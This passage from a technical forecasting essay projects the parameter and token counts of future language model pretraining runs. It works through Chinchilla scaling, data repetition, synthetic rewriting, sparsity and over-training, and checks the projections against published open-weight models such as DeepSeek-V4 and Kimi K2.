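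Chai and Xiong found that repeating one chunk several times before moving to the next raised the loss, sometimes by a lot, compared with spreading the repeats across the whole run. Highly predictable text also lost its value faster when repeated.

Hiding random parts of the input during training offers a modest gain. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) adds the price of data to the calculation. The best plan is Chinchilla's when data is free, and shifts towards less text and more passes over it as data becomes expensive.

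For dense models, a forecaster can count repeated tokens as worth nearly as much as new ones for up to about four passes over the data. Beyond five or six passes, the published estimates disagree too much to rely on the more generous ones. Jha and colleagues found that sparse models seem to tolerate fewer passes.

### A scenario with 20 passes

Nesov's *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* takes repetition about as far as a forecaster reasonably could. It assumes 100 trillion tokens worth keeping and 20 passes over them, for a total of 2,000 trillion. To get the model size, Nesov extrapolated Meta's original Llama 3 fit to about 70 tokens per parameter at this scale. Muennighoff's experiments seemed to show that the best ratio rises when text repeats, so Nesov then roughly doubled it, to 150:

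$$N = \frac{2\times10^{15}}{150} \approx 1.3\times10^{13}, \qquad C = 6ND \approx 1.6\times10^{29}$$

The resulting model would have 13 trillion active parameters and use about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. With 2025 chips, the run would take 15 million Nvidia B200s, 30 gigawatts and $800 billion. Nesov expected later chips to make the run cheaper.

Newer evidence undercuts both main assumptions. Under Muennighoff's formula, the 2,000 trillion tokens are worth about 1,190 trillion fresh ones. But 20 passes is more than twice Chai and Xiong's critical number, which is about 9 at this ratio, so the true figure may be far lower. The 2026 experiments don't support doubling the ratio. In Chai and Xiong's fits, the best ratio was slightly lower with repeated text than with fresh text, and Lovelace's law also favours larger models. With the same 1.6e29 FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, the model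 would have 37 trillion parameters and make 7.3 passes instead of 20, which is still a lot of repetition.

The essay's other suggestion, that 50 trillion well-chosen tokens used five times might be better than 250 trillion used once, has held up better. Nesov based it on one of Muennighoff's experiments, which he considered weak evidence. In that experiment, discarding the worse half of a dataset and training twice on the rest worked better than training once on everything.

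### Synthetic data

Models can also write training text, and producing enough of it is not the difficulty. In early 2024, OpenAI was generating 100 billion tokens a day, a rate at which the text for the 1e28 run would have taken five years to write. AI companies now generate far more each day.

Generating good text takes compute, however. Epoch AI considered a developer that uses its best current model to write the training text for a successor with ten times the training compute. The older model, with N parameters, has to match the quality of the new model's own output. Epoch AI's earlier research suggested that reasoning step by step, with ten times the usual compute per token, would make up for a tenfold gap in training compute. Writing a token then takes 10 × 2N = 20N FLOP. The new model has √10 times as many parameters, so training on that token takes 6√10 N, or about 19N FLOP. The two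 are nearly equal, so using synthetic data would roughly double the compute needed.

In a projection, generating synthetic data reduces the compute left for training. If the 1e28 FLOP run has to generate all its own data, 5e27 FLOP remain, enough to train a model with 6.5 trillion parameters on 129 trillion tokens. Epoch AI called the estimate very speculative and left synthetic data out of its ranges.

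The best-known risk of training on synthetic text is model collapse. If each generation of models learns from the last one's writing, rare facts and unusual phrasing drop out, and the text becomes more uniform and less like what people write. Villalobos and colleagues cite several experiments that found this, or found that the benefit of more data fades sooner when models wrote it. They also cite replies showing that collapse is much less of a problem when developers keep human text in the mix and vary the synthetic text. In mathematics and programming, software can often check answers and discard the wrong ones, so errors need not build up. Software can't check essays or history this way, though a second model can judge them, rather unreliably.

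Many developers now use a cautious kind of synthetic data, in which a model rewrites existing documents in another form, such as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured the best share of rewrites in the training text when the compute budget also has to cover the rewriting. For general web text, this share rose from under 10% at 3e18 FLOP to a predicted 32% at 1e22. They tested the prediction by training four models with up to 22 billion parameters at 1e22 FLOP, and the one with 32% rewrites had the lowest loss.

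Their results also bear on whether a model trained on synthetic text can outperform the model that wrote it. The rewriter, SmolLM2-1.7B, was small but had been trained with about ten times as much compute as the new model. The new model still predicted text better on 10 of 16 sources.

A second experiment is closer to the situation of a frontier developer, who has no better model to use. Roberts's team trained a model on 5 billion tokens, had it rewrite the same text, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original and rewritten text. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, this method beat the best result from repeating the original text. With repetition alone, the 3-billion-parameter model got worse after three passes.

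So rewriting can get more out of a fixed stock of text, at least once. The experiment covered only one round of rewriting, so it provides little evidence about collapse over many generations, and even the 1e22 FLOP run used a millionth of the compute in the worked example. For predicting general web text, the fitted share of rewritten tokens levels off at about 32%. At that share, 100 trillion tokens of natural text would yield only 147 trillion training tokens in one pass, though the best share may be higher when natural text is scarce. For mathematics and code, the fitted share rose to 100%, partly because the rewriter had been trained on better examples of both than the natural text contained. Reading a document and rewriting it takes about 4 FLOP per parameter for each token written, so if the rewriter is as large as the new model, rewriting 32% of the tokens adds a modest 21% to the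 compute.

### Training a larger model on fewer tokens

A developer that can't or won't find more tokens can still spend the compute on parameters. With D fixed, the model size follows from the cost of training:

$$N = \frac{C}{6D}$$

A 1e29 FLOP training run capped at 300 trillion tokens would have about 56 trillion parameters (1e29 / (6 × 3e14)), or 5.4 tokens per parameter. Without the cap, the Chinchilla rule would give 29 trillion parameters and 577 trillion tokens.

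Under the refitted loss formula, the penalty for limited model size falls from 0.0100 to 0.0080 and the penalty for limited training rises from 0.0083 to 0.0106. The reducible loss rises by only about 1%, from 0.0183 to 0.0185. A compute-optimal run could have reached the same loss with 6% less compute. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the same formula to different web text, and with their constants the saving would be 14%.

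These figures are probably too optimistic, because the formula assumes that extra parameters are just as useful when text is scarce. Applying Muennighoff's discount for excess parameters raises the waste to 24%. The table compares this with repeating the text until the model reaches 20 tokens per parameter. All percentages are relative to a run with enough fresh text.

| Compute (FLOP) | Unique tokens (trillions) | Parameters with one pass (trillions) | Waste, plain formulas | Waste, with the discount | Waste if text repeats instead |
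|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e28 | 100 | 17 | 6% to 12% | 21% | 4% |
| 1e29 | 300 | 56 | 6% to 14% | 24% | 5% |
| 5e29 | 300 | 278 | 41% to 51% | 75% | 25% |
| 1e29 | 100 | 167 | 56% to 64% | 86% | 36% |

Repeating data takes less compute in every row, though the last two columns come from the law most favourable to repetition. The experiments by Lovelace's team suggest that the best plan combines a few passes over the data with a model larger than the Chinchilla rule prescribes, though a larger model also takes more compute to run.

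The last row shows a real shortage. With only 100 trillion tokens and a single pass, a developer would waste more than half of a 1e29 budget under any of these estimates. Few companies would do that when repeating the text is so easy.

The data shortage therefore changes little in the 1e28 example. The dense model needs fewer than two passes over 100 trillion good tokens. Fivefold over-training takes about four passes, and the 1-in-8 sparse model takes about three. Both are within the range where repetition does little harm to dense models.

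At 1e29 FLOP, a forecaster who counts only text should cap the total at about 500 trillion tokens, or five passes over the available text. The dense model then has 33 trillion parameters and 15 tokens per parameter, close to the unadjusted projection. Over-training or sparsity would raise the requirement to 1,000 trillion tokens or more, so a projection that includes either at this scale must also assume that images, video or synthetic text will supply much of the data.

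## Combining the adjustments and checking them against trained models

Over-training and sparsity both change the ratio of tokens to active parameters, so a forecaster can multiply their factors together and solve once:

$$\rho = 20 \times r \times m, \qquad N_{\text{act}} = \sqrt{\frac{C}{6\rho}}, \qquad D = \rho\,N_{\text{act}}$$

Here r is the over-training factor, and m is the factor by which sparsity raises the best ratio, about 3 for a model with 1 in 8 parameters active. The data limit applies if D exceeds the number of tokens available. The forecaster then sets D to that number and recalculates the active parameters as C/(6D).

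### The 1e28 example from start to finish

Suppose a developer has 1e28 FLOP of pretraining compute, which the middle budgets reach between 2028 and 2029, and plans to serve the model widely (r = 5). It can use 500 trillion tokens, or five passes over 100 trillion tokens of good text.

| Step | Active parameters (trillions) | Total parameters (trillions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per active parameter |
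|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla ratio, dense | 9.1 | 9.1 | 183 | 20 |
| Fivefold over-training | 4.1 | 4.1 | 408 | 100 |
| 1 in 8 parameters active | 2.4 | 19 | 707 | 300 |
| Limit of 500 trillion tokens | 3.3 | 27 | 500 | 150 |

The combined projection is a model with 3.3 trillion active parameters and 27 trillion total parameters. It has about a third as many active parameters and 2.7 times as many training tokens as the plain Chinchilla rule projects.

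Over-training and sparsity together raise the ratio of tokens to active parameters 15-fold, which multiplies the tokens by √15, or 3.9, and divides the active parameters by the same factor. The data limit partly offsets this by cutting the tokens by 29%, and because the compute is fixed, the active parameters rise by 41%.

The limit also halves the over-training. For this sparse design, 60 tokens per active parameter would be compute-optimal, so 150 is only 2.5 times the optimum. Under the refitted loss formula, the wasted compute is about 7%, compared with 20% for fivefold over-training, if repeated tokens are as good as new ones. However, each token served takes 41% more compute.

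A forecaster has to apply the data limit last, after the other adjustments. The dense model at 20 tokens per parameter needs only 183 trillion tokens, so a forecaster who checked the supply at that point would find no shortage, and the later adjustments would then raise the projection to 707 trillion without another check.

Multiplying r by m somewhat overstates the need for tokens, because sparsity weakens the case for over-training. The dense model justifies r = 5 if inference takes as much compute as pretraining, which happens at about 1.2 quadrillion inference tokens. A sparse model can process the same tokens with less compute. Solving the equations again with inference fixed at 1.2 quadrillion tokens gives about 195 training tokens per active parameter instead of 300, with 2.9 trillion active parameters and 570 trillion training tokens. That many training tokens is still over the limit,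 so the last row of the table doesn't change.

Five passes over the data may be too many for a sparse model. Four passes give the developer 400 trillion training tokens, and the model then has 4.2 trillion active parameters out of 33 trillion. A teacher model with r = 1 avoids the problem because it needs only 316 trillion tokens for its 5.3 trillion active parameters.

### Ranges for 1e27, 1e28 and 1e29 FLOP

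The table gives a central projection for each budget, with a range in brackets. All counts are in trillions.

| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e27 | 0.75 (0.5 to 2.9) | 6 (4 to 23) | 224 (58 to 316) |
| 1e28 | 3.3 (1.7 to 9.1) | 27 (13 to 73) | 500 (183 to 1,000) |
| 1e29 | 17 (8 to 33) | 67 (33 to 133) | 1,000 (500 to 2,000) |

With compute fixed, the low end of the token range corresponds to the high end of the parameter range. The low end for tokens assumes 20 tokens per active parameter, capped at 500 trillion tokens. The high end assumes 600 tokens per active parameter, the ratio for a model with 1 in 8 parameters active that is over-trained tenfold, capped at 2,000 trillion tokens. The total parameter counts assume that 1 in 8 parameters is active at 1e27 and 1e28 FLOP and 1 in 4 at 1e29. A sparser model could have far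 more total parameters.

The 1e29 row needs different assumptions because the model would otherwise be too large for the hardware. With only 500 trillion tokens, it would have 33 trillion active parameters and, in a 1-in-8 design, 267 trillion in total. A linked group of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chips has room for about 75 trillion. The developer therefore needs more data, a denser model or both. The central projection assumes that images, video and synthetic text double the supply to 1,000 trillion tokens and that 1 in 4 parameters is active. That leaves little room for over-training, with r at about 1.4.

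In the central case, the 500-trillion-token limit starts to restrict training data at about 5e27 FLOP, slightly below the middle budget for 2028. Beyond that point, most extra compute goes into parameters. Between 1e27 and 1e29 FLOP, active parameters grow 22-fold and tokens 4.5-fold, whereas the Chinchilla rule would multiply each by 10.

### Models with published dimensions

Few developers of the most capable models publish parameter and token counts, so the best test comes from open-weight models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two, Pro and Flash, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one from Nvidia. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) cover two models from a South Korean programme to build national AI systems. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review article, provides the figures for DeepSeek-V3, and *Kimi K2* reports that its model was trained on 15.5 trillion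 tokens. The token count for Llama 3.1 405B is calculated from Meta's planned training compute of 3.8e25 FLOP.

| Model | Active / total parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | 6ND (FLOP) | Tokens per active parameter | Chinchilla rule at the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 / 405 | 15.6 | 3.8e25 | 39 | 563 billion, 11 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 / 671 | 14.8 | 3.3e24 | 400 | 165 billion, 3.3 trillion |
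| Kimi K2 | 33 / 1,040 | 15.5 | 3.0e24 | 475 | 159 billion, 3.2 trillion |
| A.X K1 | 33 / 519 | about 10 | 2.0e24 | 303 | 128 billion, 2.6 trillion |
| A.X K2 | 33 / 688 | 8.2 | 1.6e24 | 248 | 116 billion, 2.3 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 / 550 | 20 | 6.6e24 | 364 | 235 billion, 4.7 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 / 284 | 32 | 2.5e24 | 2,460 | 144 billion, 2.9 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 / 1,600 | 33 | 9.7e24 | 673 | 284 billion, 5.7 trillion |
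| Kimi K3 | 104 / 2,800 | 42 to 70 (estimate) | 2.6e25 to 4.4e25 (estimate) | 400 to 673 (assumed) | 466 to 604 billion, 9 to 12 trillion |

*Kimi K3* gives the parameter counts in the last row, but the token and compute figures assume that the model's ratio lies between those of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the row does not test the rule.

The plain rule does reasonably well for Llama, the only dense model, overestimating its parameter count by a factor of 1.4. For the sparse models, it overestimates active parameters by a factor of 3.5 to 11 and underestimates tokens by the same factor. The rule therefore needs adjustment before it is used for a modern sparse model.

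The adjusted method is much more accurate. In the small experiments, m was about 3 with 1 in 8 parameters active and 6 with 1 in 32, so it doubled when sparsity rose fourfold. Interpolating between these values gives m = 3√(s/8), where s is total parameters divided by active ones. The next table uses r = 5 to predict each model's active parameters from its compute. The last column shows the r that would have given the model's actual count.

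| Model | Share active | Active parameters (billions) | Prediction with r = 5 (billions) | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | all | 405 | 252 | 1.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1 in 10 | 55 | 57 | 5.4 |
| A.X K1 | 1 in 16 | 33 | 28 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 in 18 | 37 | 35 | 4.4 |
| A.X K2 | 1 in 21 | 33 | 24 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1 in 22 | 13 | 29 | 25 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 in 32 | 33 | 29 | 4.0 |
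| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 in 33 | 49 | 52 | 5.6 |

Four of the seven sparse models are within about 12% of the prediction. This is encouraging because r = 5 came from estimates of serving and reinforcement learning compute, not from these models.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the only model here for which the method's projection is clearly wrong. DeepSeek trained it on almost as many tokens as Pro, although it has about a quarter as many active parameters. A developer that has assembled a large dataset can easily use it for every model in a family, which leaves the smaller ones heavily over-trained. The method is therefore better suited to the largest model in a family.

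The test checks only the product of r and m. If sparsity raises the ratio only 2.4-fold when 1 in 32 parameters is active, as Ludziejewski's law predicts at 1e22 FLOP, then r is about 10 for Kimi K2 and 14 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The split between r and m matters for a teacher model, where r is 1 and the ratio depends on m alone.

These models also don't test the data limit, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are a third of the 100 trillion tokens of good text assumed above. Even Llama used about 260 times less compute than the 1e28 run.

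Developers have divided extra compute between parameters and data differently. DeepSeek tripled its training compute from V3 to V4-Pro, mostly by training on 2.2 times as many tokens, with only 1.3 times the active parameters. The Kimi Team instead more than tripled its active parameters between K2 and K3. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the team argued that open developers had worked hard on reinforcement learning and inference while most of their models stayed at around a trillion parameters.

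Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier models are over-trained by up to 100 times relative to Chinchilla. That would mean 2,000 tokens per parameter, which is close to the ratio of DeepSeek-V4-Flash but three times that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A 1e28 FLOP run at 2,000 tokens per parameter would need about 1,800 trillion tokens. Part of any over-training figure like this reflects sparsity, which raises the ratio even in a compute-optimal model.

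When a model's size is undisclosed, researchers can only estimate it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates size from how many questions about obscure facts a model answers correctly. Its estimates for four Kimi models, each with about 1 trillion parameters, range from 682 billion to 1.4 trillion. Even an exact total would not be enough to test the rule, because 6ND requires the number of active parameters and training tokens.

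### How better algorithms affect the split

Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute. Whether this changes the projected counts depends on what the new methods improve. Suppose they make each parameter as useful as g_N old ones and each token as useful as g_D old ones:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{(g_N N)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(g_D D)^{\beta}}$$

If α and β are equal, as they nearly are in the refit, the best counts for a fixed budget change as follows:

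$$N \propto \sqrt{\frac{g_D}{g_N}\,C}, \qquad D \propto \sqrt{\frac{g_N}{g_D}\,C}$$

When g_N and g_D are equal, their effects on model size and token count cancel. The developer trains a model of the same size on the same number of tokens, but it performs as well as one trained by older methods with g_N × g_D times the compute.

A gain in data efficiency alone shifts the best split toward parameters. If each token becomes four times as useful, the best plan has half as many tokens and twice as many parameters. The dense 1e28 model would then have 18 trillion parameters and train on 91 trillion tokens. Making each parameter more useful has the opposite effect, which is why sparsity raises the best number of tokens per active parameter.

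A published compute saving is therefore not enough to predict how the counts will change. A tenfold saving could leave the dense 1e28 run's token count at 183 trillion, lower it to 58 trillion if the saving came entirely from data efficiency, or raise it to 577 trillion if it came entirely from parameter efficiency.

The largest recent compute saving comes from Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). Magic, which builds coding models, matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model with about 50 times less compute, for roughly $0.5 million. It then used ten times as much compute to train a model that predicted held-out text better than any available open base model. The improvement came from dozens of changes to the architecture, optimiser, training objective and data.

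The saving depends heavily on the text. Relative to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it was 48-fold on private code, 21-fold on mathematics papers and 120-fold on computer science papers. Magic chose its training data to favour coding and AI research, so part of the saving reflects a narrower goal. For comparison, the overall gain from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 was about 2.5-fold.

Better data seems to account for much of the longer-term progress. Patel and Han took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models with different combinations of them, using up to 1e19 FLOP. Newer data reduced the compute needed to reach the same scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

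If the whole 12-fold gain came from more useful tokens, the formula would cut the best ratio from 20 tokens per parameter to below 2. In experiments on heavily filtered web text, the best ratio was between 10 and 12, so better data probably also helps a model make better use of its parameters. Gains on multiple-choice tests also may not carry over to loss.

Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare. Strict filtering also leaves less text and forces more repetition. If Patel and Han are right, a developer training at 1e28 FLOP might keep much more than 100 trillion tokens of web text, and the data limit would be higher than the projection assumes.

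Newer models show both kinds of gain. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on fewer tokens than A.X K1, with the same number of active parameters, yet A.X K2 scored over 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks. *A.X K2 Technical Report* attributes the improvement to better data processing. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a base model with 8 or 16 billion active parameters that performs about as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, which has 49 billion.

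Over the longer run, the gains seem to have been fairly balanced. Epoch AI estimates threefold progress a year, which implies a 27-fold improvement over three years. Yet the more reliable estimates of the best dense ratio, made with training methods from 2022 onward, all fall between about 9 and 29 at 1e28 FLOP, with no clear trend over time.

### The fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026

This balance may not last, given OpenAI's loss record. The loss began falling roughly seven times as fast in February 2026, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of the evaluation group METR. They dated the change by fitting two straight lines to the published losses, leaving out OpenAI's internal model.

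Steady growth in compute can't explain a sudden acceleration. Under the refitted formula, quadrupling compute every year lowers the reducible loss by 22% a year, so each year's drop should be smaller than the last. An acceleration requires a jump in compute, better methods or both.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a combination. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used its idle computing capacity for a quick series of larger runs. gw presents this as the default explanation that others have to beat, without claiming that it is certainly true. It fits the record well, since thezvi notes that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

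The shape of the curve may also be partly a measurement artefact. OpenAI's held-out dataset is small, and its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could affect the comparison if OpenAI did not correct for it. thezvi mentions both concerns but doubts that measurement explains the pattern.

Pachocki expects more to come and thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive as soon as 2027. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. If loss kept falling at the rate it has since February, it would take five to six months to reach that range from 0.76, the level at which a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

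None of this overturns the Chinchilla rule. Loss figures alone don't show how OpenAI divided its compute between parameters and tokens. If larger budgets caused part of the drop, the rule accounts for them through C. If better methods caused the rest, the split changes only to the extent that they favour parameters or tokens. But the ratio becomes less reliable for forecasting the faster methods change. One large advance in data efficiency could make the token counts for 2029 and 2030 several times too high, and researchers have a strong reason to look for one when text is scarce.

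### Common errors in published projections

The most damaging mistake is to use total parameters in 6ND. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this gives 3.2e26 FLOP, which is 33 times the real figure and almost as much compute as Grok 4's training run. Forecasters also make the reverse mistake when they read the rule's N as a sparse model's total parameter count. In the worked example, the plain rule gives 9.1 trillion parameters, while the combined projection has 27 trillion in total.

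Including reinforcement learning compute in the pretraining budget inflates the projected parameter and token counts. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum comment, suggests that the two stages used almost equal compute for Grok 4. If so, only about half of the model's 5e26 FLOP went to pretraining. The Chinchilla rule then gives 1.4 trillion parameters and 29 trillion tokens, compared with 2.0 trillion and 41 trillion for the full amount.

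Some forecasts use "effective compute", which multiplies physical FLOP by the gains from better algorithms. It is a reasonable measure of how good a model will be, but C = 6ND needs physical compute, because better algorithms don't make the chips perform more operations. If algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute is 27 times physical compute after three years, and using it in the rule makes the parameter and token counts each 5.2 times too high. Lower precision can cause similar confusion. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, and its loss averaged less than 0.4% above that of 16-bit test segments, but the run still took 6.6e24 operations.

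The combined projection's 500 trillion tokens already include repeats, which are easy to count twice. A forecaster who treats all 500 trillion as unique and plans four passes over them gets 2,000 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that appears to support a run of 1.2e30 FLOP instead of 7.5e28, which is 16 times too high.

The adjustments can also be double-counted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of 673 tokens per active parameter already reflects both over-training and sparsity. Multiplying it by 15 again gives a 1e28 FLOP model with 0.4 trillion active parameters and 4,100 trillion tokens. Without that extra factor, the model has 1.6 trillion active parameters and 1,060 trillion tokens, which is still twice the data limit.
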